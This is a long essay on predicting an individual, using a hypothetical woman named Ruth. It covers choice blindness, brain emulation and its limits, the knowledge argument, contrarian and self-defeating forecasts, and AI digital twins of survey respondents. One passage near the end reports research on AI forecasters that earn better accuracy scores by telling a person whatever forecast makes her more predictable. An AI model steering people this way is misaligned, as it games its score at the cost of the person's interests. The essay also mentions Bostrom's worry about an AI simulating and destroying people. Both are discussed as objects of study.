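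In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in a computerised version in Singapore, which used faces, noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Their preferences shifted towards the faces they had been led to think they chose, but the shift lasted minutes rather than days or weeks.

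People may notice that their choice has been swapped without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the photograph they had rejected as their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. But when the experimenters later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones. The ten people who had reported no swaps remembered about as many as everyone else, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened more after a swap than after a normal trial, even when they didn't report the swap.

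A second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had done. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time and later picked out 43%. They neither reported nor remembered 26%. Their pupils widened on those trials too, which suggests that they registered something unexpected. But a widened pupil doesn't show that someone consciously noticed the swap, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate how much they noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his own experiment had confirmed that people weren't simply afraid to speak up.

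Given Grassi and colleagues' results, we can't safely assume that people who don't report a swap failed to notice it, especially in computerised experiments. But a modeller who relies on what people say still has a problem. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap also said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, although they hadn't chosen it. Those reasons were false whether or not they had noticed the swap.

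### What is left to model

These experiments don't show that people construct all their preferences on the spot, which would leave no values for a model of Ruth to contain. The student's answers about the bets depended in a regular way on how the question was put, and he presumably preferred more points to fewer throughout. A modeller could predict him with one entry for choices and another for prices, much as Elga and Rayo represent someone who can use different information in different situations. But the modeller couldn't find a single answer to which bet he valued more.

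The choice-blindness experiments mostly involve things that people don't care much about, such as strangers' faces. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report swaps when they were confident in their choice. They also cite an experiment in which children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

Ruth's concern for her father could therefore be stable even if the salary she would accept to move away from him is not. Suppose again that her expected gain from the Bristol job is 8.5. If someone asks her to choose between the two jobs, she might picture her father alone and put the loss at 9. If someone asks what salary would persuade her to move, she might think mainly about money, and her answer might imply a loss of 6. She would refuse the job in the first conversation and accept it in the second, so no single number would describe how she weighs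 the same concern for her father against the job.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly. A ranking of options leaves out what people's values mean to them, and some values may have no common scale on which to rank them. The paper suggests treating preferences as constructed from people's values and reasons, and proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to the systems' social roles rather than simply satisfy preferences.

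On this approach, a model of Ruth would record that she thinks a good daughter doesn't leave a parent who is losing his sight, and that she takes pride in her work at the hospital. It could leave open how she weighs these against a higher salary until she has to decide. It would also be more useful to someone advising her, who could ask whether a carer or frequent visits would address her concern about leaving her father.

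The modeller would still have to decide which of Ruth's stated reasons to believe. If she says she is staying out of loyalty, he can check whether loyalty also explains why she visits her father every Sunday and turned down a holiday when he was ill. Guilt might explain both equally well. But if she feels relieved when a visit falls through, and never misses her father, most people would say she acts out of guilt. They would be relying on a shared view of what love is like, which they didn't learn from watching Ruth.

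## Copying the brain instead of describing the mind

Someone who copied Ruth's brain would not have to work out whether she stays in Leeds out of love or guilt. If the copy ran the same processes as her brain, it would refuse the Bristol job for the same reasons as Ruth, whatever those were. Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco brain emulation company, writes that a successful upload should feel like the person and have their values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions.

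Philosophers who disagree about beliefs could mostly agree about such a copy, so work on it could start before their argument was settled. On Schwitzgebel's view, the copy would have Ruth's beliefs if it had her dispositions. Quine could say that rival interpretations of Ruth fit the copy equally well, and Churchland could say that neither Ruth nor the copy has any beliefs.

Externalists might object by citing Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of him that greets his friends. Davidson held that the duplicate meant nothing by its words, because it had never learned them from contact with the world. But a copy of Ruth would get its memories of her father from Ruth, who got them from knowing him. An externalist could accept that this is enough for the copy to think about the same man.

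### From a brain to a running program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. They distinguished a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the language model will probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

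Making an emulation takes five steps:

1. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons meet at which synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.
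3. Modellers estimate how readily each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse acts, using recordings from living brains where they have them.
4. A computer works out the activity of all the neurons from one moment to the next. Ideally, it also simulates a body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.
5. The modellers compare the results with brain activity or behaviour that they didn't use to build the model.

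The first step requires cutting Ruth's brain into slices, because scanners that work on living people can't make out single neurons or synapses. With present methods, then, nobody could have both an emulation of Ruth and a living Ruth to compare it with. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to forecast what she will do on Friday.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The third step is necessary because the same wiring can produce different behaviour. In a common simple model, a neuron's state is a single number that decays over time and rises when signals arrive, and the neuron fires when the number reaches a threshold. Suppose the number starts at 0 and the threshold is 10. At each step the number falls by a tenth, and then one synapse adds 4. The number goes from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84, so the neuron fires at the third step. If the synapse adds only 0.9, the number approaches 9 and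 the neuron never fires. Both neurons would look the same on a diagram that showed only which neurons are connected.

Electron microscope images show some clues to a synapse's strength, such as its size, but little about the chemicals and receptors involved. They also don't show signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons release substances that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how other neurons respond, for seconds or hours. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in a worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram suggested.

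Connections also strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear as an animal learns. A copy whose connections couldn't change might behave like Ruth for a minute but couldn't get used to a new job. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs, or whether it must include the brain's non-neuronal cells. If Ruth's memories of her father depended on a molecule the scan didn't record, the copy might talk like her but lack her reason for staying.

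### Worms, flies and mice

The counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from a shorter web version of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 6,200 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Whole brain |
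| Mouse | About 70 million | About 500 million per cubic millimetre | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the worm in 1986, but no one has yet completely emulated the animal. BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in a virtual body and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring diagram. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in their results continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

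The fly has a better simulation. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons using the wiring of one fly's brain and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae.

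This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone can explain a lot. But the model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and it doesn't learn. Shiu's team also had to test it against other flies, since the one that supplied the wiring was dead. Even genetically identical flies have different habits, such as tending to turn left or right, that last for days. The 91% measures how well the model predicts flies in general, whereas a model of Ruth would have to capture what makes her different from other people.

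In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of this kind of brain model controlling a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from Shiu's 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which connected the model to a body. It also reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, owns shares in Eon. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Preserving Hope asked how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. It also asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the pattern of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing. Carboncopies also criticised the announcement and called for agreed standards of success.

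By September 2026, after the release of a wiring diagram that covered a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how these flies worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The one in the best-known video had been over-trained on a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw.

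Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to videos the mice hadn't seen. It is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it learned from activity and not from wiring. Emulating a whole mouse brain would be far harder. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't record from all of a mouse's neurons at once, and modellers would have to work out how most of them behave from their structure. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping the wiring of a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Newer software has greatly reduced the need for checking.

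Researchers have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them copies a particular person's brain. One simulation of the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons connected according to statistical rules, and ran 578 times slower than real time. In the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in detail, software found about 16,000 cells, and the first published version included only 104 that people had fully checked. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that emulating a whole human brain is likely a few decades away.

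### Brain models of 228 people

A less detailed model might still predict an individual's behaviour. *Digital Twin Brain* (Takahashi, Soda and colleagues, 2026) modelled 228 people, 139 of whom had psychiatric disorders. The models were based on scans showing which regions of each person's brain tended to be active at the same time while the person rested. One artificial neural network turned this pattern into settings for a second, which predicted the person's button presses and brain activity during two tasks. In one task, people pressed one of two buttons in response to pictures of faces and shapes. The other was the Stroop task, with three possible answers, which tests how well people can respond to the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning.

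The models matched people's choices 94% of the time in the first task and 90% in the second. According to the paper, participants gave the right answer about 97% of the time in the first task. Someone who knew nothing about them and always predicted the right answer would have matched about 97% of their choices in that task, slightly more than the models did. Tomorrow's World Today reported accuracy of over 90% without mentioning how easy the tasks were.

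Reaction times are a better test, because they differ from person to person. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.90 in one task and 0.85 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Takahashi and colleagues had trained the system on the first half of each person's session and tested it on the second half. For people not in the training data, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.42, so the predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between people. In the main test, the system may have used the scan partly to identify which person from the training data was pressing the buttons.

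The press account also said that the system could predict how people might respond to medical treatments. The "treatments" were changes to numbers inside the models, and no patient received one. Takahashi and colleagues say that predictions for new people aren't yet accurate enough for clinical use. Their models aren't emulations, because the second network isn't built like a brain. The results show that a brain scan contains some information about how quickly someone will press a button, which is very different from how Ruth weighs her father against a job.

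### Using a copy that nobody understands

If someone in the distant future had a working copy of Ruth, they could use it without understanding it, much as people use their own brains. They could offer the copy the Bristol job and see what it said.

The owner could also save the copy's state and restore it before each question, so that hearing one offer doesn't affect its answer to the next. No interviewer can do this with Ruth. The owner could try £50,000, restore the saved state and try £60,000, then repeat the offer after telling the copy that her sister was moving back to Leeds. If chance affected Ruth's decisions, the owner could run the same offer 1,000 times with different random disturbances. If the copy refused 700 times, its probability of refusing would be about 0.7, give or take 0.03. An owner with bad intentions could use the same method to find whatever would make her say yes.

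These experiments would show what affects Ruth's decision, but not always why. If she refuses less often when her sister is nearby, the reason could be love or guilt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions the hope that emulations could provide a "ground-truth" for human values. But Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to a copy as much as to Ruth, so somebody would still have to decide which of the copy's choices expressed a value and which were mistakes.

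### Knowing every fact about homesickness

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and screens, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson says that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concludes that some facts aren't physical. This is known as the knowledge argument.

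The owner of Ruth's copy could be in Mary's position. If he had never been homesick, he could watch every simulated neuron while the copy thought about leaving Leeds and still not know how the thought felt to her. Physicalists, who hold that all facts are physical, have several replies to Jackson.

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He says we find it hard to imagine knowing every physical fact, so we imagine someone who just knows a lot. If Mary knew every one, and someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how her brain should react to yellow. But working out from her reactions that a banana is blue doesn't seem the same as knowing beforehand what blue looks like.

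Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight, just as someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability when they first manage to ride. A critic could object that people seem to know what some experiences are like without having these abilities. Most people looking at a very particular shade of red know what it is like while they are looking, but couldn't imagine it accurately afterwards or pick it out from similar shades.

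Brian Loar developed a third reply, that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Just as Ruth might find out that the firm's director is the woman she liked at the conference, Mary might discover that the brain state she had read about is the experience she is now having. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ruth identifies the director through two different facts, her job and her appearance. If Mary likewise identifies her experience by how it feels, Jackson can ask whether her books included how it feels. Loar answers that we think about our own experiences directly, without needing a further fact to pick them out.

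Jackson later became a physicalist and rejected his own conclusion. But Lewis and Loar both accept that reading couldn't have given Mary what she gains when she first sees red. If either is right, someone could own a physically complete model of Ruth that leaves out no facts and still not know what her homesickness is like. The argument doesn't establish whether the copy would be homesick.

### Whether the copy would have a mind

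Functionalists think it would. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, as in Lewis's definition of thirst, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, the copy is homesick if it has a state that arises when it thinks of leaving Leeds, makes it dwell on its father and makes it want to stay.

David Chalmers supported a similar conclusion in 1995 by imagining that someone replaces a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that send exactly the signals the neurons would have sent. Ruth would still behave normally and say she missed home after this replacement. If her feelings faded during the replacement, she would be badly wrong about what she felt, even though she could think as well as ever. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded her feelings would stay the same.

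John Searle disagreed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English for answering questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In this version, the man in the room operates a set of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The usual reply is that the whole system understands, and the man is only one part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the entire system and run it in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can say that the man's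 head would then contain two minds, and that he has no more insight into the second than Ruth has into her individual neurons.

Searle often pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and gives the same answer. The dispute is whether thinking is more like a storm or arithmetic, and his example of the room doesn't settle that. It relies on our finding it incredible that pipes could understand anything. If we didn't already know that brains understand things, we might find it just as incredible that a kilogram or so of wet cells could.

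Functionalism doesn't imply that everything that behaves like Ruth has a mind. Ned Block made this point in 1981 by imagining a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent for an hour, but it would only be looking things up. Nobody could build it, because even if a questioner had just ten possible remarks at each of fifty turns, the programmers would have to write 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument only requires that such a machine is conceivable.

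A table of this kind for Ruth, covering every situation she could meet, would predict her behavior completely without thinking. It would also lack the inner states that functionalists care about, which a faithful emulation would have. But its makers would have to work out the entries, and if they did so by running an emulation of Ruth through every situation, any suffering the emulation went through would have happened before they had a harmless table.

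Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, argues that even a machine with the right inner workings couldn't be a person. He says there must be a definite answer to how many people are present, and that for computers there isn't one. Suppose ten computers run the same intelligent program in step, and an eleventh would correct any that drifted from the others, but none ever does. We could count ten minds or one, and Pruss thinks only convention could decide.

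This makes it hard for an owner who runs Ruth's copy on ten machines to know how many people he is questioning. It is less convincing as proof that he is questioning nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that even for human beings, there can be no definite answer to whether someone is still the same person. If he was right, the difficulty of counting the people among the copies doesn't show that there are none.

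### Harming someone in order to predict them

If a detailed enough model of Ruth would be a person, using it could be wrong even if Ruth never found out. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon. They also point out that a copy could run faster than a brain. If Ruth's copy ran a thousand times faster and its owner left it alone in an empty simulated room for an hour, the copy would experience about six weeks of solitude.

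People who want predictions have a reason to do worse things than this. To find out how Ruth would cope with her father's death, the owner could tell the copy that he had died, watch its reaction, restore the saved state and repeat this hundreds of times. Each run would improve the forecast. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very capable AI might create and destroy huge numbers of simulated people to improve its understanding of human psychology, which he calls "mind crime".

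There is no sign that anyone has done it. When some people worried in September 2026 that others were torturing virtual flies, Mineault replied that the simulated brains weren't conscious. The danger Bostrom describes would require far more detailed models, and functionalism or something like it would have to be true. If Searle is right, even a perfect copy would show grief without feeling it.

Since nobody can yet prove who is right, Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that we look for a test that never clears a program that is a person, even if it wrongly flags many harmless programs as possible people. The test would presumably clear a spreadsheet of Ruth's past choices, but it would flag an emulation of her brain. Someone who wanted to predict Ruth and be sure of hurting nobody would therefore have to use a cruder model than an emulation.

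## What happens when the person can see the prediction

Suppose someone uses a model of Ruth, whether an emulation or something cruder, to predict that she will refuse a job in Bristol, and Ruth reads the prediction before she decides. She might ignore it, or she might be so annoyed at being predictable that she accepts the job, although she would have refused it otherwise. Because of cases like this, some people think that no model of a person can be complete if that person has access to it.

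### A description that changes when someone believes it

The brain scientist Donald MacKay made a version of this argument that doesn't depend on Ruth being annoyed. He didn't object to treating people as mechanisms. In a talk, *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he discussed how scientists could study the brain the way they study the heart or the lungs. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), he supposed that an observer could write down the complete state of someone's brain and work out what she would do.

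MacKay assumed that any change in what Ruth believes involves a change in her brain. Suppose the observer's description is correct at noon on Thursday. If Ruth reads it and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state it describes, because she now has a belief she didn't have before. MacKay granted that the observer might be able to allow for this by describing the state her brain would be in if she believed the new description. But the new description is correct only if Ruth believes it, so she makes no mistake if she rejects it. He concluded that no complete description of her brain is one she would be right to believe and wrong to reject. In this sense, her choice is "logically indeterminate" for her until she makes it, even if a silent observer can predict it perfectly.

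"Indeterminate" seems the wrong word. The sentence "Ruth has never thought about the Clifton Suspension Bridge" may be true until she reads it. There was still a fact about whether she had thought about the bridge, but she couldn't learn it by reading the sentence. There may likewise be a definite fact about what Ruth will do if nobody tells her anything.

MacKay's argument is also stronger for complete descriptions of the brain than for forecasts of behaviour. A new belief might change thousands of synapses without changing what Ruth does. If someone tells her she will visit her father on Sunday, she will probably agree and go.

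### Machines that predict themselves

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a machine governed by exact laws could not predict all of its own future states. To do so, it would need an up-to-date description of itself, including the part producing the description. If recording one step takes the machine ten more steps, then after 1,000 steps it has recorded at most 100, and the description keeps falling further behind.

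A program can contain a complete copy of its own instructions, so a machine's description of itself can be finite. But if the program runs the copy to predict its own output, the copy has to run its own copy first, and so on, and none of them produces an answer. Similarly, if Ruth consulted an emulation of herself before every decision, a faithful emulation would have to consult another emulation first. She could ask what she would do if she had no emulation to consult, but the answer might not apply to her.

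Popper also used Kurt Gödel's work on questions that a formal system can't settle about itself. He suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether it could answer such a question later. This argument is less convincing, because an engineer could build a computer that rejected all such questions, and that computer could predict its own rejections.

Ruth can still predict much of her own behavior, such as what she will eat for breakfast. Popper's argument rules out only a self-model that covers everything, including its own workings.

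### Someone who always does the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about the choice itself. An announced forecast of that choice would fail, but Scriven argues that a secret one can fail too. In one of his examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver can tell, without being told, that the insurer expects him to have another accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result.

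Suppose Ruth is a contrarian of this kind. She knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that she would accept the job, she would refuse it, and vice versa. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information must contain a mistake or imply neither choice.

One objection is that Ruth couldn't defy someone who knew everything about her. Scriven replies with an experiment in which a predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Even if the predictor is only guessing, each announcement has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. Scriven defies the announcement in all ten rounds, and the chance that none of the ten matched is 1 in 1,024.

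Ruth could also avoid prediction by tossing a coin, but a model could still be predictively complete, because it could correctly give each choice a probability of one half.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven assumes without argument that Ruth and the predictor can both have enough time for their calculations. Each has to work through the other's calculations. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other has. If Ruth has ten hours, a predictor with eleven can finish, but Ruth would then need twelve. If only the predictor finishes, Ruth doesn't know which choice to avoid, and his forecast comes true. If he can't finish, he has to guess.

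Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a contrarian with enough time to escape him, and for any contrarian a predictor with enough time to predict her. But they see no reason to think that one contrarian could escape every predictor. She might if she had unlimited time, but a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then perhaps neither would ever finish.

Scriven's argument has another gap. Suppose the predictor runs out of time and guesses "accept", as he always does when he is stuck. Ruth knows this and refuses. The facts about the two of them implied that she would refuse, and a third person could have worked this out. Scriven answers that Ruth could defy the third person too, if she wanted to and knew what that person knew. But he admits that a contrarian with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. Ruth has two options, so if one predictor says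 that she will accept and another says that she will refuse, one of them will be right.

Lewis and Richardson's reply helps only a predictor who keeps his forecast secret, because Ruth needs no time to work out a forecast he has announced.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Economists faced a similar problem with published forecasts. If a forecast of high prices leads farmers to plant more, prices may fall. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a published forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it. That year, Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections.

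Suppose Ruth is only mildly contrary. If someone tells her that she will accept the job with probability *p*, she accepts with probability 0.8 − 0.4*p*.

| Probability that the forecaster announces | Probability that Ruth then accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.48 | 0.608 |
| 0.608 | 0.557 |
| 0.571 | 0.571 |

The first three forecasts are wrong because Ruth reacts to them. To find one that is still correct after she hears it, called a self-consistent forecast, the forecaster solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.571. This may differ from the probability that she would accept if she heard no forecast. If that probability is 0.7, the correct forecast is 0.7 if it is kept secret from her and about 0.571 if it is announced.

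Simon's proof covers any reaction in which the true probability changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. At a forecast of 0, the true probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at 1, it can't be higher. So the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

A yes-or-no contrarian has no such point, because she does the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts. Announcing a probability that she will accept doesn't help if she accepts whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise. The true probability then jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5, and never equals the forecast.

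A contrarian can't defy every forecast just by reversing the percentages, although Scriven thought she could. If the forecast gave a 70% chance that she would accept, she would accept 30% of the time, but a forecast of 50% would come true. To defy every forecast, her probability of accepting has to jump abruptly at some point as the forecast changes. If it changed steeply but smoothly around a forecast of 50%, some forecast would still come true, but it would be close to 50% and tell the forecaster almost nothing about what she would do.

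Jumps can occur in elections too, as Scriven pointed out against Simon. Suppose 53% of voters would support a candidate, including 5% of all voters who would drop him if the forecast showed him winning. He gets 48% if the forecast puts him above 50% and 53% otherwise, so no published forecast of his vote can be correct.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also sets out to refute Simon. Other critics object that his proof treats votes as if they could vary continuously. The objection hardly matters in an electorate of millions, where one vote barely changes the percentage. In economics, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

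A newer paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), reports that forecasters can always predict social events with statistical accuracy, however their predictions affect what happens. This seems to contradict the points above, but statistical accuracy doesn't require getting each person right. Suppose a forecaster faces 1,000 yes-or-no contrarians. He tells half of them that their probability of accepting is 0.49 and the other half that it is 0.51. The first half all accept and the second half all refuse. His average forecast of 0.5 matches the proportion who accept, but he hasn't given any of them a useful forecast of their own choice.

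### Why a better computer wouldn't help

Something can defy predictions without having free will, or even a mind. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a forecast of which light will come on, the box turns on the other one. Such a box would be easy to build, and its behaviour could be deterministic. A computer could predict it perfectly if the forecast entered were someone else's. But if the box receives the computer's own forecast, the computer can't be right, even with unlimited time and information, because its forecast helps cause what the box does.

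Ismael also explains why determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone in the universe could predict everything. To derive the future from the laws of physics, a predictor would have to know the total state of the universe at some time, and know that nothing was missing. According to relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so events too far away for the predictor to know about now could still affect what happens later.

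This limits how much anyone could predict, but it doesn't seem to be why the predictor fails with the box, since distant events are unlikely to affect which light comes on. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, similarly argues that imprecise measurements don't explain the failure, because an engineer could design the box so that small errors in the predictor's information didn't matter. Dorst prefers the explanation that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future, so a predictor who is going to meet such a box can't already know all the laws. Ismael and Dorst disagree about why the predictor fails, but they agree that it can't give a working box a correct forecast.

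*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves more general limits, which apply to any device that observes, remembers or predicts the world it is part of. For example, suppose a device is asked whether its answer to this question will be "no". Answering "yes" is wrong because the answer wasn't "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it was. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) adds that such limits would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and for agents more powerful than any possible computer.

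Similar reasoning applies to two people who model each other. Suppose Ruth's machine has to predict whether the modeller's machine will answer "yes", while the modeller's machine has to predict whether Ruth's will answer "no". The two machines can't both be right. If Ruth's answers "yes", it is right only if the modeller's also answers "yes", but then the modeller's is wrong, because Ruth's didn't answer "no". If Ruth's answers "no", it is right only if the modeller's also answers "no", but then the modeller's is wrong, because Ruth's did answer "no".

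Wolpert's results show that no computer or other device, however powerful, can answer every question about a world that contains it. But they give no reason to doubt that a modeller could predict whether Ruth would take the job if she never saw his prediction.

### What a hidden observer can know

A predictively complete model of Ruth would have to cover the situations in which she reads a forecast. If she is a yes-or-no contrarian who would otherwise refuse the job, it would contain these entries:

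| Situation | Ruth's response |
|---|---|
| She reads no forecast | She refuses |
| She reads "You will refuse" | She accepts |
| She reads "You will accept" | She refuses |

All three entries can be correct, and the owner of an emulation could find them by trying each situation on a freshly restored copy. So Ruth's contrariness doesn't make a complete model impossible, but it does prevent the owner from truthfully telling her which choice she is about to make. If Ruth owned the model, and always looked up its prediction for her present situation and did the opposite, that entry would be wrong. The model therefore couldn't be complete while she owned it, though it might be if she were less contrary.

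These arguments don't limit an observer whose forecasts Ruth can neither see nor work out. To keep it that way, the observer may have to hide more than the forecast. Scriven's contrarian can reconstruct a secret forecast if she knows what it is based on, and can guess at one from what the predictor does. If the Bristol firm suddenly offered Ruth a flat with a spare room for her father, she might wonder how it knew about him. Scriven advises a predictor who has secretly obtained useful information about an opponent to save it for a very large gain, because using it may give the secret away.

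Someone who openly uses a model to advise Ruth therefore faces a limit that someone who uses it secretly does not, so a manipulator has a practical reason to hide the model from her. But showing Ruth a forecast doesn't always protect her, because she may go along with it. Ismael notes that some questions make any answer true, such as asking a machine what answer it is about to display.

Suppose Ruth lacks confidence and takes forecasts as advice. She accepts with probability 0.9 if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and with probability 0.2 if it is lower. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 are then both self-consistent, because either one is accurate once she has seen it. A recruiter who wants her in Bristol can therefore influence her decision by telling her 0.9, and a hospital manager who wants her in Leeds can do so by telling her 0.2.

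An AI system could have the same effect without anyone intending it. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study AI systems that are scored on the accuracy of their forecasts and can affect the outcomes. Suppose the score penalises the square of the error, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. If the system tells Ruth 0.2, its average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If it tells her 0.9, the average penalty falls to 0.09, because she becomes more predictable. The system would get its best score by telling her 0.9, whether or not moving to Bristol was good for her.

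## How well individual people can be predicted

An observer can, as far as logic goes, predict what Ruth will do if she never learns of the prediction. Most of the evidence on how well anyone can do this in practice comes from digital twins, and most of it concerns answers to survey questions.

### A thousand people and their simulations

Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised in November 2026 with newer AI models). An AI interviewer first talked with each person for about two hours about their life, family, work and opinions. The participants then took a personality test, played games for real money, and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the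 interview.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, information about one person at a time and asked it to answer questions as that person would. They withheld the person's own answers to the test questions and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview.

| Method of prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
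| Giving everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller AI model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
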